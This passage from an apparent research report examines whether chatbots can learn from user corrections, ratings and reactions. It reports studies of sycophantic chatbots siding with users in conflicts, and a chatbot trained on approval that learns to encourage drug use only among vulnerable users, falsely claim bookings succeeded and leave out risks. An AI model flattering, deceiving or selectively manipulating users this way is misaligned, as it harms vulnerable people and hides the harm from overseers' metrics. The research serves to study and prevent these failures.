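OpenAI could have checked some of the #keep4o complaints in a similar way. To test the claim that GPT-5 was less creative, it could have shown writers unlabelled answers from both models and asked which they would use. A clear preference for GPT-4o would have suggested a real loss of quality, while no preference would have suggested that familiarity or the model's name mattered more. This test would not show whether a companion was good for someone. That would take a long-term comparison like the one Meta could have run on its characters.

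The demands for notice and an explanation were easier to assess, because OpenAI could meet them without deciding whether GPT-4o's warmth was healthy or whether the protesters spoke for anyone else. It gave users no time to prepare in August 2025 and 15 days in 2026.

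## Corrections typed in conversation: useful signal or noise

Most dissatisfied users are more likely to write back to the chatbot than to complain in public, as the #keep4o campaigners did about GPT-5. They type "no, I meant the other file" or "that's wrong, try again". Such messages can show what was wrong and how to fix it, and companies already have many of them in their chat logs. Researchers disagree about whether training on them improves a chatbot. In July 2025 Liu and colleagues found that it helped with short questions but not with harder ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that faulty evaluation has hidden the value of these corrections.

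### Finding corrections in chat logs

A correction looks like any other message, so a company first has to find it. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) introduced a method for finding feedback with a language model and extracted more than 170,000 pieces. Its five categories, which Liu and colleagues adopted, are praise, repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification ("Are you sure?").

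The study used two public collections of conversations. The LMSYS collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and many of its users were therefore testing the models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats, and is closer to everyday use.

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 of these conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. *Feedback by Design* cites another study that found feedback in only 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or fewer than 4%. The samples differ a great deal, since every hand-labelled conversation had at least two user messages and the LMSYS ones came from an earlier dataset of conversations containing feedback.

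Automatic searches for feedback also make many mistakes. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini search whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. A newer model may do better, but a company should check its search against hand-labelled conversations before concluding that users' feedback is noisy, because some of the noise may come from the search.

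Liu and colleagues left praise out of their main training method. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and LMSYS users often praised a model for helping them get around its safety rules. Typed praise is therefore no safer as a training target than thumbs-ups, which Meta's engineers rejected for training their characters.

### Training on complaints

For each collection, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. GPT-4o mini wrote two new answers to each original request, one from the request alone and one after also seeing the old answer and the complaint. If someone asked for a chart and then wrote "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", the answer written with the complaint would include the label.

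The researchers then trained two open models, Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, to imitate one set of answers or the other. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are harder and about five times as long. GPT-4 graded both tests.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
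|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three cases and made little difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered all four scores. Liu and colleagues describe this as "no gains on the harder benchmark", which understates the result for Vicuna, since it ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Mistral improved greatly on both tests, but mainly because it was imitating a stronger model.

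Complaints weren't a good guide to which requests to train the models on, either. On WildBench, models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well as those trained on requests that had led to complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users have left unsaid. This helps when a request is brief, but users in WildBench state explicitly what they want. A model that adds what earlier users found missing may therefore depart from their instructions. A company that tested only on short questions would have seen an improvement and released a model that was worse at long, detailed tasks.

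### Was the scoring at fault?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether corrections help a model fix an answer. They took 1,000 corrections from real conversations and had two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the weaker Qwen3-8B, revise each criticised answer once with the user's correction and once without it.

A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each revision against the user's correction to determine whether the problem was fixed. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the correction and chose the better one.

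| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the correction | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the correction | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the correction | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the correction when only that one fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

Both models fixed more problems when they had the correction, but the judge usually preferred the revisions made without it. The last row is the most important. It covers 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 274 for Qwen3-8B, and a reliable judge would have chosen the fixed answer in nearly all of them.

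Don-Yehiya and colleagues also put known errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about coding and maths. One database command for deleting inactive accounts lost the word "inactive" and would have deleted every account. The judge chose the original over the damaged answer at least 96% of the time. But when it compared two revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which had repaired the error, it chose the repaired one 54.6% of the time.

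The judge could evidently detect most of these errors when nothing else differed, but the revisions also differed in tone and layout. Models that had no correction to work from changed these more, and the judge seems to have rated that polish above a small but essential repair.

The judge may also miss the same errors as the reviser. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the error without help, but only 72.2% where it had needed the correction. A user's correction is most useful when it contains something the model would have missed, but those are the cases where a similar model is least able to recognise that it helped.

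### Where the reply is weak

The figures for real conversations depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro deciding correctly whether a revision fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared its decisions with a human annotator's on 63 answers and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each approve 80% of answers. If they decided independently, they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 75.7%, kappa is (0.757 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.24.

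Kappa was low on the real conversations, at 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the deliberately damaged answers. The low figure weakens the 34% and 54% results in particular, because the same automatic check was used to select the cases. If the check wrongly marked only the revision made with the correction as fixing the problem, a judge who preferred the other revision may have been right.

The check also favours revisions written with the user's correction, because it tests whether a revision does what the user asked, and each model had seen the correction for only one of its two revisions. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a revision that changes a correct answer to Sydney addresses the complaint but is wrong. Users can make such mistakes honestly, and a company also has to consider deliberately false feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the check is only an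 approximation on real conversations.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the judge was not the only problem. They used a reward model to compare their two sets of new answers. Given only the original request, it scored the answers written with the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Given the complaint as well, it scored them higher in 48% and 44% of cases. Hiding the complaint clearly put those answers at a disadvantage, but they still won less than half the time when it was included.

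This may have happened because GPT-4o mini was given the old answer along with the complaint. Many of the old answers came from much weaker models, and revising a poor answer may give a worse result than writing a new one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model the old answer in both conditions.

Bias in the judge also doesn't easily explain why training on complaints raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded both with the same instructions. GPT-4 may have graded the harder questions less reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues can't settle this, because they revised answers without training a model.

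The evidence that corrections help a chatbot repair its current answer is therefore fairly strong, especially for the damaged answers, but whether they help after training is still uncertain. A company testing this should show the correction to the grader and, where possible, use checks that don't depend on an AI judge, such as running the code. People can't easily replace the AI judge. In a small human comparison, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the answers were too long and specialised for annotators to compare reliably.

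Some training methods avoid comparing whole answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only". The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word), first without the complaint and then with it:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

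In this formula, *π* is the probability the model assigns, *yᵢ* is the token, *x* is the original conversation, *o* is the complaint and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer before that token. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.05 with it, the difference in natural logarithms would be about −2.5. Training would then make that comma less likely, but the word "YES" could keep its probability. A thumbs-down would apply to the whole answer, including the part that was right.

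### Corrections meant for one person

That formula doesn't show whether other users would want the same change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The correction is clear and useful to that user. But if a company trains the model to answer the original request with the vegan recipe, other people who ask for pasta may get one too.

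The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each correction would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Corrections that pointed out factual errors, faulty reasoning, safety problems or missing essentials counted as general, while requests such as "Make it shorter" counted as personal. Gemini classified only 47.9% of the corrections as general. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions, judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

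Liu and colleagues don't describe a similar filter. If about half of their complaints were also personal, their models learned many preferences that a later user might not share. That could explain some of the drop in WildBench scores, since requests there already specify what the user wants. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by repeating the training without the personal complaints and checking whether the scores recover.

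A company can still use personal corrections. If the user agrees, it could save the vegan preference for their later chats without changing the shared model. It could also train the model to ask about dietary needs when they matter.

Sorting corrections one at a time can discard useful information, though. A single "Make it shorter" may reflect one person's taste, but if a third of users write it after the same kind of answer, those answers are probably too long. A company should count corrections that seem personal before setting them aside.

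### Why people are vague or say nothing

Even a vague correction can help. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told Qwen3-8B only that a damaged answer was wrong, it repaired about 10 percentage points more of the errors than it did without feedback. Naming the problem raised the gain to 17 points, and saying how to fix it raised it to 32. However, every damaged answer was meant to contain an error, so calling one wrong was nearly always accurate, and the same feedback from real users is less reliable.

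*Feedback by Design* examines why people don't give chatbots more detailed feedback. Researchers from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University interviewed 16 people. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work, and five, including teachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler tasks. The study groups the participants' difficulties into four barriers.

Loss of common ground means the chatbot has drifted from the task. Ten of the 16 participants mentioned this, and several said they would rather start a new chat than explain everything again. Poor verifiability means users can't easily check an answer. Some only glanced at the answer's structure, so they would not have noticed a false detail. The communication barrier is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong. One participant said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". The last barrier, informativeness,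 covers messages such as "try again", which give the chatbot too little information. One participant blamed "sheer laziness" for simply repeating requests.

The less experienced users were especially likely to give up, and some didn't know they could correct a chatbot at all. Typed corrections therefore have their own participation bias, because they come mostly from people who notice errors, can describe them and are willing to keep trying. A user who closes the chat after a confusing answer leaves no correction for the company to learn from.

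The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface that lets users comment on highlighted passages, compare versions of an answer and open a panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people, recruited mainly through technology companies and universities, completed one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT.

| Average per participant | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
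|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity was not statistically significant, but the others were. Participants did not rate the finished writing or their own productivity significantly higher with FeedbackGPT, and nine felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. Companies may want such tools mainly for better training data, in which case they are asking users to do extra work for little immediate benefit. Comments attached to a passage seem the best place to start, because users don't have to explain at length which part is wrong.

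### When a model learns from reactions every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when mistakes in reading users' reactions build up. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day, and each night he trained it on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. He ran this process 127 times with simulated users, and each run lasted between six days and a year. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model.

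Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model was tested regularly on 50 shopping tasks it had not practised, and its score began at about 13 on a scale of 0 to 100. When Kongsilp trained it on purchases that really met the request, its score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two.

Kongsilp then had a separate model score what the user said. This worked fairly well while the simulated users reacted plainly, with four of five runs scoring between 34 and 59 after two weeks. He next made the users more lifelike, so that some gave up politely. One wanted loafers in size 6.5, got nothing, and said "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The separate model gave this reaction its top score, so the failed attempt became training data. After the first night, three of the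 five runs had each learned from one to three such goodbyes, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 as the model largely stopped buying anything.

A new version of the reader first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. When users in recorded reactions complained politely or gave up, it mistook this for success 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. But by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. The stricter reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when Kongsilp used the true outcomes. Too few examples may have caused the decline, but he did not test this by limiting the runs with true outcomes to two a day.

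Across 97 of the two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training data usually ended with lower scores (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces little except failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader with WebShop, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at or near zero.

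These were very small models, and on WebShop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A large chatbot trained on millions of reactions wouldn't collapse because of three polite farewells. But if users are often polite about failures, collecting more reactions won't cancel out the error. A company could reduce that error by ignoring reactions with no clear verdict and testing the model on unseen tasks after every update.

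Reading politeness correctly isn't enough when users don't know whether the task succeeded. Kongsilp also used a customer-service test in which the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the model for cancelling flights that it had not cancelled. The improved reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but the task had failed in 80% of the conversations it accepted. The larger of the two models tested completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

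The model's score also fell when Kongsilp trained it on the true outcomes, to 13%, compared with 4% when it learned from customers' reactions. With only three runs per condition, that gap could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers' reactions. Airline bookings made up most of its successes after training on true outcomes, and it got worse at phone support, which it never practised.

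An airline can check whether a booking changed before it treats a customer's thanks as evidence that its chatbot succeeded. A company whose chatbot explains a medical result or a tenancy agreement has no such record, and the user may not discover an error for months.

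## Experiments on flattery and manipulation: when approval and benefit diverge

Users may also like an answer for the same quality that makes it bad advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts. People gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side than to one that didn't, and afterwards they were less willing to apologise to the person they had quarrelled with.

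### How often chatbots side with the user

The researchers collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. They gave the posts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and had another model check whether each answer endorsed the writer's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed it in 51% of cases.

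A Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's response described the user's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The human endorsement rate for these posts is 0%, but only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts that the forum had condemned, so the comparison overstates the usual gap between chatbots and people. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models still did so considerably more often. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Some of these models are now old, and less sycophantic successors such as GPT-5 might score lower on the same test.

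### Eight rounds about a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own. According to KIOS's radio report on the study, *AI's a suck up*, the participants may have been at fault in these conflicts, which included misunderstandings with a friend or a former partner. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss the conflict for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

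Another 1,605 people took part in two simpler experiments. They imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one answer that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower their ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the answer endorsed their actions.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (two experiments) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07, +1.55 | +1.03 |
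| Willingness to make amends | −1.34, −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64, +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47, +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61, +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83, +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the real conflicts, people with the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right (an average of about 5.2 instead of 4.2) and were 10% less willing to make amends (about 4.4 instead of 4.9). When participants wrote a message to the other person, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

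Nobody established who was to blame in the real conflicts, so feeling more in the right was not always a mistake. A woman who has spent years apologising to a bullying brother may benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong. But the endorsing chatbot took the user's side whatever had happened. A bigger weakness is that the other chatbot disapproved instead of staying neutral, so the experiment can't separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism.

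### What a rating straight after the answer measures

A company that asked these people for a rating straight after the chat would have concluded that the endorsing chatbot was better. The advantage is modest for any one person. The margin of error for the quality ratings in the real conflicts implies that they had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they varied) of about 1.41. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the chance that a random rating of the endorsing chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one is

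$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.46}{1.41\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.23) \approx 0.59$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A preference of 59% to 41% is hard to notice in a few dozen ratings, but a reward model trained on a million ratings would learn it easily. Reinforcement learning could then magnify that preference, as it did Meta AI's habit of saying "bye".

Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the chatbot's answer has changed the opinion that the rating is based on. If a chatbot convinces a man that a quarrel was his brother's fault, he will also believe that the chatbot judged it correctly. Written comments might not reveal the problem either, since participants often described chatbots that sided with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

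Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the answers and whether people thought a human had written them. A warm tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. People gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI, but those answers influenced them just as much. A company that made its chatbot less warm but let it keep endorsing everything would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

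### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng's experiments lacked. Cheng and Lee also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent of Cheng's work. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

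After each conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood, and found the conversation more helpful, than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the experiment, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and did not differ in emotional well-being. The choice of topics also made the study more likely to find harm, because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise.

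Another experiment, with 1,099 people, partly contradicts the idea that flattery turns users against others. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no less able to see that person's perspective. Perhaps much of the difference Cheng found arose because the disapproving chatbot made people more contrite. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and someone can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person more than before.

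Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose which one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that gave everyone the sycophantic style would be going against the choice of the other 45%.

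### Where approval levels off

More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had each of 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model than GPT-4o. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

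Users rated the accurate version lowest, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. They also found the accurate version less respectful than the other three. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accurate version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

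A company that followed ratings like these would move away from the accurate version, but not all the way to the most sycophantic one. The ratings also wouldn't show the company if its model had become that sycophantic. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences in approval. The users who gave the ratings had not taken part in the factual test, so the results do not show that people liked the false answers. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the accurate version because it disagreed with them or because of how it did so.

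The accurate version also didn't measurably help users in the other experiment, in which 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's advice. The final emails were about equally good with all four versions.

Users sometimes prefer the less flattering chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, participants found the task more engaging and felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic of two chatbots. They may have preferred it because they could see whether their work was going well, whereas it is harder to see whether advice about a quarrel is working. But one participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted his incorrect theory, and another blamed his own questions for his poor results with the more sycophantic one.

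### Thumbs-ups on Claude

Those ratings all come from volunteers in experiments, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used ratings that the public gave to Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot could lead users to believe something false, give up their own moral judgement or act against their values. In one example, a chatbot writes every message a man sends to a woman he is dating and tells him how long to wait before replying.

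Conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than conversations overall. This doesn't prove that users rewarded the harmful part, since people who let a chatbot make decisions about their romantic relationships may give higher ratings in general. Each kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

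The researchers found about 50 instances in which users came back and said they had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, sometimes at once, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". If a user had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, that rating would have stayed in the data as praise unless the company could link it to the later regret.

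### Training a model on approval alone

None of these studies trained a chatbot on the ratings it received, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already done so with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users, writing replies where a task needed them and judging how satisfied each user would be.

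In each round, the chatbot answered many users, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method that learns from single likes and dislikes. The new version then talked to the next set of users, and the rounds continued until approval stopped rising. The table shows the four tasks.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
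|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see this | Hearing that it worked | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To support even extreme views |

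The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user in these tasks could be won over this way. That is unrealistic, especially in the first task, because many people struggling with drugs want a chatbot to help them resist. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that task with two kinds of user. Most approved of sound advice, while a minority, as small as 2%, approved when the chatbot encouraged their drug use.

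### How a model learns to mislead 2% of its users

The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give the others sound advice. It could treat the two groups differently because a language model's answer depends on the whole conversation, including what the user has revealed about themselves. Each simulated user had a short background, and the backgrounds of the 2% suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

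Suppose the chatbot happens to tell one of these users that a little heroin would be fine, and the user approves. Training makes such answers more likely in similar conversations. When an independent-minded user gives the same answer a thumbs-down, training makes it less likely in conversations like that one. After many examples, the model's answers depend on the signs that distinguish the two groups, even if nobody has told it to look for vulnerable people.

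An invented example shows why the average rating wouldn't reveal this. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among the vulnerable 2% of users, 10% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 90% | 10% | 88.4% |
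| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

When the chatbot starts to harm the vulnerable 2% of its users, its average approval rises from 88.4% to 90%, so the harmful version would win an A/B test. Complaints would also fall, because the users it harms were previously the most likely to complain. Separate ratings for the vulnerable group would be misleading too, since their approval would rise from 10% to 90%.

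To detect this behaviour, a company would have to read the answers these users received. General tests may miss it, because they may contain none of the signs that trigger it. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that misled 2% of its users scored about the same as it had before training. Safeguards used during training to prevent the behaviour had mixed results.

### From simulated users to real ones

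Williams and colleagues show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in practice. They designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they describe the advice task, in which a harmful choice leads to a good experience, as unrealistic. They found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test deployed chatbots or involve real users.

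The chatbot in these experiments was trained mainly on approval. Companies usually train on a mix of scores, and the others might outweigh approval from a small group of users. Real vulnerable users also don't come with a description of their character.

The real risk is harder to dismiss because the effect didn't depend on the background stating that a user was gullible, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have far more information about a user than a short description provides. A group making up 2% of users would also supply about 20,000 of every million ratings if its members rated as often as everyone else.

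The flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update was so obvious that users spotted it within two days. If the update had flattered only one user in 50, most people who checked would have found nothing wrong.

### Rating an answer after the outcome is known

A company could keep using ratings but collect them after users have learned how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. For example, a customer might want a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. The chatbot has information about which televisions offer it, but the customer has to ask.

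If the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the chat, the rating depends on how good they expect the television to be. A false claim about the resolution raises that expectation and therefore the rating. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and whether it met the requirement before a simulated customer rated the conversation. The chatbot's claims couldn't change the television's actual resolution, so a lie that led to an unsuitable purchase no longer raised the rating.

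The researchers trained one chatbot on instant ratings and another on delayed ratings. A language model gave both sets of ratings, but the researchers then tested the chatbots with 200 people. Each person had a requirement for a product, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

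The researchers also measured how well each decision served the customer:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they bought nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product was unsuitable} \\ \dfrac{\text{cheapest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it was suitable} \end{cases}$$

A customer who paid $500 for a suitable television when another cost $400 would score 0.8.

| Average result | Trained on instant ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
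|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Benefit to the customer (*U*) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. But a company that looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, and might even choose the first.

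This is the most direct evidence that informed ratings can improve a chatbot, but the task suits the method unusually well. Each customer had one clear requirement, and the researchers could reveal at once whether the product met it. The purchases were also part of an experiment, so nobody was left with an unsuitable television.

### When waiting isn't enough

People don't necessarily give better-informed ratings just because more time has passed. Ibrahim's participants rated their chatbot after each of 12 conversations over three weeks, and those with the sycophantic chatbot continued to find it more helpful than others found the neutral one. They hadn't seen what better advice might have achieved. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 instances in which people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had supported, and had often acted on them. Most still held those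 beliefs when they wrote again, so asking them for a later rating might have brought more praise.

Ratings can also change as people get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a questionnaire, while others used one with no personal information. Repeated use affected how useful and competent the chatbot seemed, and how close people felt to it, more than whether it knew anything about them. A company that saw better ratings on day five than on day one might therefore credit its memory feature for an improvement that came from familiarity.

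Later ratings also bring back participation bias, because people who have stopped using a chatbot are unlikely to answer questions about it. A company could reduce this problem by contacting everyone in a random sample, including those who have left, and by asking about events as well as satisfaction. A week after a woman asked for help with a message to her sister, the company could ask whether she sent it, how her sister replied and whether she would send it again. She still couldn't know how her sister would have reacted to an apology, which only a randomised comparison between versions of the chatbot could estimate.

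## Feedback given in bad faith: BlenderBot 3 and later tests

The people in those experiments rated the chatbots sincerely, even when flattery had shaped their opinions. Other users give ratings they know to be false, for fun or to change what the chatbot tells everyone else. Meta had to plan for such users in August 2022, when it put its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

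BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters, could search the web and stored notes on what users told it. It was open to adults in the United States who agreed to let Meta publish their conversations for research, though they could untick a box to keep a conversation private. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude". The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

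### Hostile users and dishonest ratings

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 of these conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. About 31% of users rated at least one message. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 2% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to a similar share, so ratings were far more common than hearts on Meta AI.

Xu and colleagues estimate that 30% of users were hostile or toxic, but the figure depends on the threshold used. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of conversations. A 2% threshold would raise that share to 42%, and a 1% threshold to 47%. Publicity also affected the figure, since people who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch behaved much better than those who came after the news coverage. Many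 in the later group wanted to talk about Facebook, its chief executive or divisive politics.

Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly. Paid annotators approved of 92% of the messages that users liked in ordinary conversations and 81% of those they liked in adversarial ones. For messages without a rating, the figures were 85% and 77%. A like in an adversarial conversation was therefore still informative, but less so than one in an ordinary conversation.

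Annotators approved of about half the messages that users disliked, if the reasons for disliking a message are weighted by how often users chose them. In the launch report, annotators agreed with 79% of dislikes, but the report counted a message as disliked if any one of three annotators disliked it, while Xu and colleagues used a majority vote. Users and annotators disagree so often about ordinary messages that a company can't assume a user who disagrees with its annotators is lying.

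### Looking for repeat offenders

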